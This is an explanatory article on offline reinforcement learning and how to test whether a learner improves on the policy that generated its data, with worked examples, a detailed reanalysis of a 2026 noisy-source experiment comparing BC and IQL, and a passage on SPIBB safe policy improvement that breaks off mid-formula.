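# Testing whether offline reinforcement learning improves on the policy that produced its data

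## Offline reinforcement learning and what it means to beat the data's source

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. The record might contain doctors' treatment choices and their patients' outcomes, or the movements of a robot arm controlled by a human operator. The program cannot try out actions while it learns, which makes the approach attractive where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts it.

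Offline reinforcement learning trains on recorded behaviour from a person or program that may have been good or bad at the task. Plain imitation can copy that source, so the added complexity of reinforcement learning is justified only if the learned behaviour is better than the recorded behaviour. Researchers test this by deliberately making the source worse by a known amount and measuring how well the learner performs. The learner may get worse along with the source, match the source's original performance, or exceed it. These results are easy to misread because a learner can beat its source by a wide margin without using the rewards at all.

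### The setting

At each moment the environment is in some *state*, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The *agent*, the program that acts, takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to every action in every state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, its record is a *trajectory*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Both the policy and the environment can be random, so a single return is weak evidence of how well a policy performs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) therefore defines a policy's performance as its expected return.

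In ordinary (online) reinforcement learning, the agent acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again. In the offline setting, as described in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), the algorithm receives a fixed set of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It must learn the best policy it can from these transitions, and that policy acts in the environment only after training. The policy that generated the dataset is called the *behaviour policy*, or the source. It is often a mixture of policies, say those of several people or of successive versions of one program.

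If the dataset contains nothing from the rewarding parts of the environment, an offline algorithm may have no way to find them. To outperform the behavior in the data, a policy has to act differently, so the algorithm must estimate what would have happened under courses of action that nobody took. In 2020, Levine and colleagues knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

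### Cloning, filtered cloning and value estimates

Behaviour cloning (BC) is supervised learning with states as inputs and recorded actions as labels. Training raises the probability that the model gives to those actions, without using rewards. A perfect clone would perform exactly like its source, but real clones tend to do worse because a small mistake leads to an unfamiliar state, where further mistakes are more likely. In the bound that Levine and colleagues give, the expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε, where ε is the error rate on familiar states, even if every action in the data is optimal. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, H²ε is 10. The corresponding term would be 0.1 if the learner could also collect labels for the states it reaches itself.

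Filtered BC sorts the trajectories by return and clones only the top slice. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) offers the intuition that its ceiling is the best performance in the dataset. Results depend heavily on the size of the slice. *Decision Transformer* (2021) compared several sizes, on scales where 100 stands for an expert or a professional player. For a simulated hopping robot, cloning the top 10% of one dataset scored 70.6, while cloning the whole dataset scored 27.6. On the Atari game Pong, with far less data, the top 10% scored 2.5 and the whole dataset 85.2. The same paper warns that one can choose the best slice only by running the resulting policies in the environment, which the offline setting rules out. A filtered-BC score with the best slice picked afterwards therefore overstates how well the method would do offline.

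Value-based methods estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, and then prefer actions with high estimates. The basic recipe is Q-learning. For every recorded transition from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes a target and moves Q(s, a) towards it:

target = r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Repeated updates carry the effect of a late reward back to earlier states, one step at a time. This lets the algorithm connect events from different trajectories, but it also lets errors spread to every estimate.

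The problem starts with taking the maximum of Q over actions. Suppose that an action a gives a reward of 5 and leads to a state with three possible actions, c, d and e, each of which ends the episode. In the data, c gives a reward of 5 and d gives 0. The data contain no examples of e, whose true reward is 0. Ignoring the discount, the correct target for a is 5 + 5 = 10. But Q is usually a neural network, which also outputs a value for e, although no data point constrains it. If that value is 20, the maximum selects e and the target for a becomes 25. The next update then passes the error on to any action that leads to the state where a is available. The finished policy takes a and then e, for a total reward of 5, when taking a and then c would have given 10.

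Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this *extrapolation error*. The errors can do harm even if they aren't biased upwards. If twenty untried actions are all worth 0, and the network overrates half of them by 3 and underrates the other half by 3, the highest estimate is still 3. An online agent would try e, receive nothing, and correct its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that correction. Estimates for recorded actions can also be wrong, because a few samples can misrepresent a transition that depends on chance, and because training gives most weight to the states that the source visited often, which the new policy may rarely visit.

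The damage can be severe. In one test by Fujimoto and colleagues, two agents learned from the same data while one of them collected it, and the other did far worse. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) used a simulated helicopter whose source policy averaged 2.27. Double-DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with no offline safeguards, averaged −0.77 after training on 3,000 transitions and 0.25 after 10,000.

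Offline methods therefore keep the learner near actions that the data contain. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) distinguishes methods that put the restraint on the policy from methods that put it on the value estimates. Three algorithms will come up repeatedly:

- BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) trains a model of the recorded actions, draws candidates from it and takes the candidate with the highest value.
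- CQL (conservative Q-learning) makes the value estimates themselves pessimistic, to discourage actions without support in the data.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) avoids asking for the value of unrecorded actions. It fits a lopsided average that leans towards the better recorded outcomes, then clones the data with extra weight on the better actions.

Staying close to the policy that produced the data conflicts with improving on it, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) observes. In BCQ, the balance depends on how many candidate actions the algorithm considers and how far it can adjust them. With a single candidate and no adjustment, BCQ amounts to behaviour cloning, and it approaches unconstrained Q-learning as both increase.

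### Denoising, filtering and stitching

In an example task, a run succeeds only if all ten actions are right, but a wrong action does not end the run. A source that picks the right action with probability 0.7 at each step succeeds in 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of its runs. In a log of reasonable size, the right action is still the most common one at every step, so a clone that always takes the most common action always succeeds. This effect, called *denoising*, raises the success rate from 2.8% to 100% without using rewards. For continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor, averaging can have the same effect if the noise is symmetric around the right torque, because the noise then cancels out.

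The clone's success depends on how it chooses its actions. If it samples them at the frequencies in the log, its success rate falls back to 2.8%. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result for models that learn from several experts, each equally likely to label any given input. A clone that samples in this way cannot beat the best expert. A clone that always picks the most likely answer can, and it needs only one expert if that expert's mistakes are uniformly random. The researchers also trained chess models on the games of weak players. When the models chose moves almost deterministically, those trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to less diverse data.

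Denoising works only if the source's errors are scattered across different actions. If the source takes the same wrong action 60% of the time at one of the ten steps, it still succeeds in 1.6% of its runs, but a clone that takes the most common action fails every time. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a body of facts and erred independently about the rest. A language model trained on the output of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Their taxonomy also covers experts who are good at different things. If each contributes mostly where they are good, a clone of the whole group can outperform every member, which matters for mixed datasets.

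*Filtering* solves the altered ten-step task. About 16 of 1,000 runs succeed, and in all 16 the source took the right action at the treacherous step, so a clone of those runs succeeds every time. But filtering needs rewards and at least some successful runs. If the original task is extended to fifty steps, the source succeeds about once in 56 million runs, so a log of ordinary size contains no successes. The clone that takes the most common action at each step still gets all fifty steps right.

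*Decision Transformer* gives a clear demonstration using data from random actions. The agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third, and it earns a reward only if it reaches the door with the key.

| Policy | Success with 1,000 trajectories | Success with 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Random source | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| BC on all runs | 1.4% | 1.6% |
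| BC on successful runs only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |

CQL also beat the policy that produced its data, but by much less. *Decision Transformer* attributes this to the number of steps over which value updates must carry a single late reward. Using rewards in a more complex way does not guarantee a larger gain, at least on a task like this one.

When returns depend on luck, cloning only the highest-return runs can produce a policy worse than the source. For example, suppose a source chooses equally often between a safe action that always returns 5 and a gamble that returns 20 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The source averages 3.5. The best 5% of its runs are all winning gambles, so a clone of those runs always gambles and averages 2. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) proves that a filtered clone achieves close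 to its filter's cut-off return, but the proof assumes an environment that is nearly free of chance and enough good runs from every starting state.

*Stitching* joins parts of different runs. In the small task above, without the untried action e, action a gives a reward of 5 at the start and action b gives 0. Both lead to the same middle state, where c gives 5 and d gives 0. The data contain only two kinds of run, a-d and b-c, in equal numbers. Every run has a total reward of 5, so the source averages 5 and a filter cannot select better runs. A clone picks a or b at the start and c or d in the middle, half the time each. Its four possible runs total 10, 5, 5 and 0, so it also averages 5.

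A value-based method works backwards. In the middle state, c is worth 5 and d is worth 0, so the start action a is worth 5 + 5 = 10 and b is worth 0 + 5 = 5. The policy takes a and then c and earns 10, although no run in the data did both. Levine and colleagues give the everyday example of a robot that learns to cook onion and carrot soup from its experience with one soup that contained onions and another that contained carrots.

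In long tasks, stitching may be the only route to a very good policy, because a complete good run is so rare. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which studies scheduling problems with data from random solutions, calculates the chance that a uniformly random source produces one particular trajectory by taking one divided by the number of available actions at each step and multiplying the results. With four actions at each of twenty steps, the chance is about one in a trillion. The individual pieces of the trajectory can still appear often in separate runs, but if a necessary piece never appears, a cautious method has no evidence on which to value it. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) likewise finds that repeated policy improvement can help greatly on long tasks, particularly where parts of trajectories fit together.

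A method that can stitch in principle may still fail to do so in practice. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* describes a test in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Some recorded runs set off in a useful direction, others reach the goal from elsewhere, and a distracting group leaves the start in the wrong direction. TD3+BC, a value-based method that is also trained to stay close to the recorded actions, struggled on this dataset, probably in part because of that added training objective.

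### What to measure a learner against

A score above the source's average could come from denoising, filtering or stitching. Telling them apart requires more reference points, and the two small tasks show how much those reference points can differ.

| Yardstick | Ten-step task (success rate) | Two-step task (return) |
|---|---|---|
| Source mean: average return of the recorded runs | 2.8% | 5 |
| Noise-free source: the source without its random errors | 100% | 5 |
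| Clone: BC on the whole dataset | 2.8% if it samples, 100% if it takes the most common action | 5 |
| Best trajectory: highest return in the dataset | 100% | 5 |
| Best policy the data support: only recorded actions in recorded states | 100% | 10 |
| Optimum: best policy in the environment | 100% | 10 |

The source's mean return is the easiest figure to obtain, but noise in the source lowers it. Fujimoto and colleagues, for example, plotted learners that ran without exploration noise against the average return of recorded episodes that included it. Part of any gain in such a comparison can come from turning off the noise. Comparing learners with the noise-free source removes that part, but it requires access to the source policy.

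Researchers often have no access to the source policy, so they compare against a clone of it instead. Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2023) state in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* that by improving the behaviour policy they mean improving their estimate of it, because the true one is unknown. The substitution can matter a lot. In the helicopter task of Simão and colleagues, a neural clone of the source averaged only 1.47 with 3,000 transitions and 1.88 with 10,000, against the source's 2.27. One of their algorithms, which falls back on that clone wherever data are thin, averaged 2.29 with the smaller dataset, which was 0.82 above the clone but only 0.02 above the source.

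Beating the best trajectory is not proof of stitching, because the fifty-step task shows that denoising can do it too. Where chance plays a large part, the best trajectory was partly lucky, and a sound policy may fall short of it on average. The best policy the data support is a fairer ceiling for an offline method. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning reaches this ceiling in small deterministic problems with complete trajectories, provided that the maximum in the target is taken only over actions recorded in that state. The optimum can be higher than this ceiling. If the untried action e had really given a reward of 20, the optimum would have been 25, but the log would have contained no evidence of it.

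Three formulas turn these yardsticks into scores. Simão and colleagues use the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (learned return − source return) / (optimal return − source return)

A value of 0 means that the learner matches its source, 1 means that it is optimal, and a negative value means that it has become worse. The formula requires a known optimum, which in practice restricts it to small or specially built environments. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, replace the optimum with a random policy as the second reference point:

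source-normalised score = (learned return − random return) / (mean return of the dataset − random return)

Here 0 is the level of a random policy and 1 is the level of the data. Their formula labels the dataset's mean "expert", however poor the policy behind it was. The third score comes from *D4RL* (2020), a set of benchmark datasets:

expert-normalised score = 100 × (learned return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

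This formula uses one fixed expert for each environment. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that all datasets from one environment share the same two reference values. The score therefore contains no information about the policy that produced the data.

The three can conflict on the same result. Suppose a random policy earns 10 and an expert, who is also optimal, earns 100. Two learners each gain 15 points over their sources, one going from 40 to 55 and the other from 20 to 35.

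| | Source 40, learner 55 | Source 20, learner 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Source-normalised score | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Expert-normalised score | 50 | 28 |

The learner with the weaker source looks much better on the source-normalised score and much worse on the expert-normalised one. Each formula also becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. This happens to the source-normalised score when the source is barely better than random, and to the share of the gap closed when the source is almost optimal.

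Researchers have varied the quality of the data in these ways:

- Action noise: they blend an optimal policy with random behaviour, as in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).
- A set performance level: they construct a source that scores a chosen amount between random and optimal.
- Collection scheme: they record one trained agent, or everything an agent did while it was learning.
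- Dilution: they mix good trajectories with a growing share of poor ones.
- False rewards: they keep the recorded behaviour and replace the rewards with wrong ones.
- Fixed quality labels: they use benchmark datasets with labels such as random, medium or expert.
- Operator skill: they compare demonstrations by skilled and unskilled people.

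## Adding noise to a known optimal policy: the 2026 synthetic-environment experiment

The most direct way to make a source policy worse is to disturb its actions. An early example, *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), took one partially trained policy for each of four simulated robots and recorded five datasets from each policy. One dataset had no noise, two had occasional random actions, and two had small random errors in the actions. In the noisy datasets, 40% of the transitions came from the disturbed policy, 40% from the undisturbed one and 20% from purely random behaviour. Behaviour cloning never beat the undisturbed policy, while value-based methods that stay close to the data usually did. But nobody knew the best possible return on these tasks, so the experiment could not measure how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved.

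Leonard Pleiss, Carolin Schmidt and Maximilian Schiffer removed that uncertainty in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) by generating the optimal policy first and building the task around it. In an appendix, they use these tasks to test two offline methods, BC and IQL, on data from increasingly noisy sources.

### A task built around its own solution

In the default task, a state consists of eight numbers between 0 and 1, and an action consists of four numbers in the same range. To create the task, a program fills a neural network with random weights and freezes it. The network assigns one action to every state, and that action counts as optimal. The reward measures how close the agent's action is to the optimal one. The environment then adds a weighted mix of the numbers in the agent's action to the state and folds the result back into the range from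 0 to 1. By default, an episode lasts 100 steps, every step brings a reward, and a bad action never ends the episode early. These defaults match the documentation of the accompanying software package, SME-RL.

The designers chose these networks and transitions so that states and optimal actions spread roughly evenly over their ranges. This makes many of the results predictable with pencil and paper.

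Pleiss and colleagues evaluate each policy by subtracting the average absolute difference between its actions and the optimal ones from 1, so the optimal policy scores 1. The training reward differs slightly because it gives no signal for actions far from the optimum. A useless policy still scores well above 0. Two independent numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, differ by 1/3 on average, so a random policy scores about 0.667. A policy that ignores the state and always outputs 0.5 scores about 0.75, because 0.5 differs from an evenly spread number by only 1/4 on average.

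The researchers also vary the complexity of the optimal policy by setting the number of layers in the frozen network to 1, 10 or 50. With more layers, the optimal action depends on the state in a more complicated way, and a learner needs more examples to reproduce it.

### The noise rule and the source's expected score

The source blends the optimal action a\* with a noise action ã:

a = (1 − α)a\* + αã

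A second frozen random network produces ã, so the noise action is also a fixed function of the state. Only the weight α is random, and the source draws a new value at every step, uniformly between 0 and a maximum noise level ν. For example, if one component of the optimal action is 0.8, the same component of the noise action is 0.2, and α is 0.5, the source outputs 0.5 for that component.

Subtracting a\* from both sides gives the source's error:

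a − a\* = α(ã − a\*)

The two networks are independent, so ã and a\* differ by about 1/3 on average. The average of α is ν/2, so the source's average error is ν/2 × 1/3 = ν/6 and its expected score is 1 − ν/6. At the highest noise level, ν = 1, the expected score is 0.833. The sources in the experiment scored 0.836, 0.817 and 0.840 at the three complexities. Small departures from the formula are expected because one random noise network may be closer to the optimal policy than another.

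Even at ν = 1, the source is halfway between a random policy and an optimal one, so the experiment has no very bad source. Because α can be close to 0 at any noise level, every dataset also contains some nearly optimal actions. The best policy the data support is therefore close to optimal, which is favourable for an offline method.

### Why the clone only matches its source

Pleiss and colleagues trained both methods with d3rlpy, an offline reinforcement learning library. By default, its version of BC outputs a single action for each state and minimises the squared difference from the recorded actions. The output that minimises this difference is the average recorded action. In this experiment, that average is

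(1 − ν/2)a\* + (ν/2)ã

The clone removes the random variation in α, but its actions are still shifted towards ã. Its average error is ν/2 × 1/3 = ν/6, the same as the source's, so it scores no better.

The library's documentation includes a warning that BC will perform close to the dataset's mean. That is true here only because of the kind of noise added. Another kind of noise with the same average size would give a very different result, as a calculation for ν = 1 shows. The calculation assumes that the clone has unlimited data and fits the average action perfectly.

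| Noise in the source | Source's expected score | Clone's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Blend with a noise action fixed by the state, as in the experiment | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Blend with a new, uniformly random action at every step | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| Random errors that average to zero around the optimal action | 0.833 | 1.000 |

With a new random action at every step, the noise actions in any given state average 0.5. The clone then lands halfway between a\* and 0.5, so its average error is half of 1/4, or 1/8. It would close a quarter of the gap between the source and the optimum without using any rewards. If the errors instead average to zero around a\*, they cancel completely, except for actions near the ends of the range. Someone running the experiment with that noise could therefore report that behaviour cloning turns a mediocre source into a perfect policy.

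The state-dependent noise action is therefore the best feature of the design. It rules out denoising, so a learner that clearly beats both the source and the clone must have used the rewards.

Experiments on robot control also show how much the kind of noise affects a clone. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) used recordings of an expert program making a simulated robot arm pick up an object and lift it to a target. They corrupted each state and each action with a probability of 20%, then trained a clone on the corrupted recordings.

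| Distribution of the errors | Clone's success rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform around zero | 74.8% |
| Laplacian around zero (more extreme values) | 54.0% |
| Gaussian around zero | 44.4% |
| Gaussian around +0.4 and −0.4, in a two-peaked mixture | 45.4% |
| Half Gaussian, half uniform, both around zero | 17.8% |
| Gaussian around +0.4 | 8.8% |
| Uniform around +0.4 | 0.0% |

Adding an offset of 0.4 makes the errors both larger and one-sided, so either change could have caused the drop from 44.4% to 8.8%. The two-peaked mixture gives a fairer comparison because its errors are about as large as those around +0.4 but point in both directions. The clone succeeds five times as often with the mixture as with the offset.

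Cancellation is only part of the explanation, though. The half-Gaussian, half-uniform errors also average to zero, yet the clone's success rate was only 17.8%. The clone did not recover fully in the other zero-mean cases either. When Chen and colleagues identified and repaired corrupted entries before training, its success rate under Gaussian noise rose from 44.4% to 90.5%. One likely reason for the incomplete recovery is that they corrupted the states too, and averaging the actions does not correct a wrong input. Their noise also affected only the recordings and not the expert's actual movements, whereas the source in the synthetic environment carries out its noisy actions.

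### How IQL gives more weight to better actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced IQL, which uses three models: the action values Q(s, a), the state value V(s), and the policy.

V(s) summarises the values of the recorded actions in a state. An ordinary squared-error loss would make it their average. IQL instead uses the *expectile loss*, a lopsided version of squared error:

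loss = w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w = τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and w = 1 − τ if it is below

Pleiss and colleagues set τ to 0.7, so an action better than the current estimate, V, gets a weight of 0.7 and a worse one gets 0.3. Suppose a state has two equally common actions, worth 0 and 10. The expectile loss is smallest at V = 7, where the upward pull, 0.7 × 3, equals the downward pull, 0.3 × 7. With τ = 0.5, V would be the average, 5, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. A setting of 0.7 is fairly mild. If the recorded actions have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is about 0.60 with τ = 0.7, compared with 0.75 with τ = 0.9.

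A squared-error loss then moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. V(s′) replaces the maximum over actions used in ordinary Q-learning, so the target doesn't depend on the estimated value of any untried action.

Finally, IQL clones the recorded actions, but multiplies the weight of each one by

exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

An action whose value is above V gets extra weight, and one whose value is below V gets less. With β = 0 the method is plain behaviour cloning, and a larger β concentrates the weight on the best actions. The default in d3rlpy is β = 3, with a discount factor of 0.99, and the description of the experiment gives no other values.

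These weights give a rough prediction of how IQL should respond to the noise level, assuming for simplicity that the training reward equals the evaluation score. At ν = 1, the best and worst recorded actions in a typical state differ in score by about 1/3. With β = 3, the best action therefore gets e¹, or about 2.7, times the weight of the worst. At ν = 0.1, the difference in score is only 1/30 and the ratio of weights is about 1.1, so IQL is almost plain cloning. Weak noise leaves little room for improvement and also makes good actions harder to tell from bad ones.

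### Gains at high noise, failure at high complexity

The researchers recorded 50,000 transitions, or 500 full episodes, for each combination of noise level and complexity. BC and IQL each trained for 20,000 updates on batches of 256 transitions, or about 100 passes over the data. Each trained policy then ran for ten episodes in the environment. Each cell in this table lists the scores of the source, BC and IQL, in that order.

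| ν | Predicted source, 1 − ν/6 | Complexity 1 | Complexity 10 | Complexity 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.998 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 0.979 / 0.979 | 1.000 / 0.803 / 0.798 |
| 0.1 | 0.983 | 0.982 / 0.981 / 0.981 | 0.979 / 0.971 / 0.970 | 0.983 / 0.801 / 0.799 |
| 0.25 | 0.958 | 0.957 / 0.956 / 0.958 | 0.960 / 0.955 / 0.956 | 0.958 / 0.797 / 0.792 |
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.901 / 0.902 / 0.938 | 0.916 / 0.913 / 0.937 | 0.918 / 0.789 / 0.791 |
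| 1 | 0.833 | 0.836 / 0.840 / 0.912 | 0.817 / 0.818 / 0.900 | 0.840 / 0.770 / 0.780 |

At complexity 1, BC stays within 0.004 of its source at every noise level, as the calculation predicts. IQL does no better up to ν = 0.25. It pulls ahead at ν = 0.5, and at ν = 1 it scores 0.912 against the source's 0.836. The share of the gap closed is

(0.912 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.46

At complexity 10 and ν = 1 the share is almost the same, 0.45. At ν = 0.5 it is 0.37 for complexity 1 and 0.25 for complexity 10.

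Under the noise rule, a clone at ν = 1 behaves as if α were always 0.5. IQL's score corresponds to an α of about 0.27, so IQL removes nearly half of the noise. The simplified weights would remove less. With β = 3 and rewards equal to the score, the weighted average of the recorded actions would score only about 0.86. The actual training reward probably differs more between good and mediocre actions than the evaluation score does.

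At low noise, the learners' own errors matter more than the source's. Even on clean data, BC and IQL lose 0.021 at complexity 10 because they don't reproduce the optimal policy perfectly. At ν = 0.1, the source is only 0.021 below the optimum, and IQL ends up 0.009 below the source. Because the gap is so small, this tiny loss gives a share of the gap closed of −0.43.

At complexity 50 both methods fail, and noise explains little of the failure. Even on perfect data they score about 0.80, not far above the 0.75 of a policy that always outputs 0.5, and at ν = 1 they are within 0.03 of 0.75. As ν rises from 0 to 1, BC's score falls by only 0.033 while its source's falls by 0.160, so BC's shortfall against the source shrinks from 0.197 to 0.070. A plot of improvement over the source, which is how the researchers present these results, would show BC doing better as its data get worse, even though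 its own score falls throughout.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that 50,000 transitions were too few to learn such an intricate policy. That is plausible, but they tested only one dataset size, and a larger network or longer training might also have helped. Whatever the cause, the learner could not reproduce clean demonstrations, so the experiment is a poor test of whether rewards can correct noisy ones.

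The published averages come with ± values, which at ν = 1 and complexity 1 are 0.11 for the source, 0.05 for BC and 0.03 for IQL. These are most likely standard deviations of the scores from step to step rather than margins of error, because the noise rule alone implies standard deviations of about 0.12 for the source and 0.06 for a perfect clone. This variation largely averages out over the 1,000 steps of ten evaluation episodes, so it casts little doubt on IQL's advantage. A more serious gap is that the appendix mentions no repeated training runs, so it is unknown how much the results would change with a new training run or a newly generated task. The similar gains at complexities 1 and 10 give some reassurance.

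### Stitching, or choosing well one step at a time

In this experiment, IQL uses rewards to outperform the policy that produced its data. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that IQL can "stitch together optimal trajectory fragments from highly noisy data", but this task, unlike the earlier two-step example, does not require stitching.

In the default task, the reward is immediate and depends only on how close the current action is to a\*. The action also influences the next state, but a perfect score is available from every state, so an agent never has to accept a lower reward now to get a higher one later. Choosing the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is therefore optimal. A learner could rank the recorded actions by their immediate rewards and clone the better ones, ignoring everything that happened afterwards.

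IQL's policy draws on good steps from many episodes. Filtering whole episodes would not have achieved as much, because α changes at every step and each episode contains a similar mixture of good and bad actions. If the steps are roughly independent, episode averages at ν = 1 have a standard deviation of only about 0.012. The best tenth of the 500 episodes would then average about 0.02 above the mean, and the best episode would score around 0.87, below IQL's 0.912. Selecting individual steps is enough to explain this result, without planning across them.

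A simple check would be to retrain IQL with the discount factor set to 0, so that Q estimates only the immediate reward. If the score stayed near 0.912, estimating future rewards would have contributed little or nothing. Another option is a *one-step* method, which estimates the value of each action assuming the source chooses all later actions, and then improves on the source once. IQL becomes a one-step method when τ is 0.5.

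Kostrikov and colleagues found that one-step methods work well on simulated running and hopping, but very poorly on mazes that require stitching, where the learner has to combine parts of different routes. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021), a method with a single improvement step had a higher median score over a large set of Atari games than several algorithms that improve repeatedly. A learner can thus improve a great deal on its data without stitching, and it takes a task like the mazes to show whether it can stitch.

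The synthetic environments have settings that would make learning harder, either by giving rewards only every few steps, so that the learner has to work out which action earned them, or by ending an episode after a bad action. The offline experiment used neither. Even with these settings, the action closest to a\* would remain the best choice for both immediate and future rewards, so a test of stitching would need a different kind of task.

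The experiment also covers only two algorithms and one family of environments. It does not include a more cautious method such as CQL, or one that adjusts actions as BCQ does, so it is hard to say whether closing 46% of the gap is a good result for this dataset or just what a mild setting of IQL produces. The optimum could be reached from the data, so a method that more strongly favored the best recorded actions might have closed much more of the gap.

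## Setting the source policy's score exactly: safe policy improvement in small problems

A learner that beats its source policy on average may still do much worse than it in some runs. This matters in fields such as crop management and clinical testing, where a bad policy can stay in use for years before its results are known. *Safe policy improvement* means using a fixed dataset to learn a policy that, with high probability, performs at least about as well as the source. A policy that is safe in this sense can still be dangerous if the source policy was dangerous.

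*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, by Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Remi Tachet des Combes, addresses this problem with an algorithm called SPIBB. The "baseline" is the source policy. The experiments use problems small enough to compute the optimal policy, so the researchers can set the source's expected return to a chosen point between random and optimal.

### Changing the source only where there are enough data

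SPIBB first builds a model of the environment from the frequencies in the data. If an action led to a certain next state in 3 of 10 tries, the model gives that outcome a probability of 30%. Plain batch learning, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL, finds the best policy in this model and uses it without allowing for errors in the model.

SPIBB uses the same model but adds a restriction. If a state-action pair occurs fewer times in the data than a threshold, N∧, the new policy keeps the source's probability for that action. In each state, SPIBB adds up the source's probabilities for the remaining actions and gives the total to whichever of them has the highest estimated value. It then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats until the policy stops changing.

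The table shows one such step for a state with four actions and a threshold of 10. The values and probabilities come from an example by Laroche and colleagues. The counts are illustrative and match the average counts expected from 40 visits to the state.

| Action | Count | Estimated value | Source | Basic RL | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
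| 2 | 16 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Actions 1 and 4 have too few samples, so SPIBB keeps the source policy's probabilities for them. It gives the remaining 0.7 to action 3, the better of the two well-sampled actions. According to the estimates, the source earns 2.6 from this state, SPIBB 3.0 and Basic RL 4.0. But the estimated value of action 4 comes from only eight samples. If its true value is 0, Basic RL earns 0, the source 1.8 and SPIBB 2.2.

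The relaxed version may lower the probability of a poorly sampled action but never raise it. Here it drops action 1 and earns 3.2, or 2.4 if action 4 is worthless. It has no guarantee, although it usually did better than the strict version in the experiments.

### What the guarantee promises

For the strict version, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

performance of the new policy ≥ performance of the source − ζ

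where

ζ = 4Vmax / (1 − γ) × √( (2 / N∧) × log(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) ) − predicted gain

The terms have these meanings:

- ζ is the largest shortfall that the guarantee allows.
- δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails because the dataset happens to be misleading.
- Vmax is the largest possible size of a return.
- γ is the discount factor. The closer it is to 1, the more steps there are over which errors can add up.
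- N∧ is the threshold. Multiplying it by four halves the first part of ζ.
- |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The factor 2^|S| allows for actions that could lead to any state.
- The predicted gain is how much better the new policy is than the source in the estimated model.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an earlier bound that requires enough samples of every state-action pair. SPIBB's bound requires them only for the pairs where it changes the policy. SPIBB's proof also assumes that the algorithm knows the source policy and that this policy collected the data. Simão and colleagues later proved a version for a source policy estimated from the dataset.

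In practice the bound is extremely loose. The main experiments use 50 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, returns between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 10. With δ = 0.05, the first part of ζ is about 236, but one policy's return can be at most 1 below another's. Reducing that part to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 56 million. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at a threshold of 10 therefore comes entirely from experiments.

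### Building a source with a chosen score

Laroche and colleagues generate random problems in which each action leads to one of four possible next states. The only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, which they place in the state hardest to reach from the start. Faster routes earn more because of discounting. The optimal policy earns about 0.6 on average, equivalent to a route of ten steps.

The source's target performance is

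target = η × optimal performance + (1 − η) × random performance

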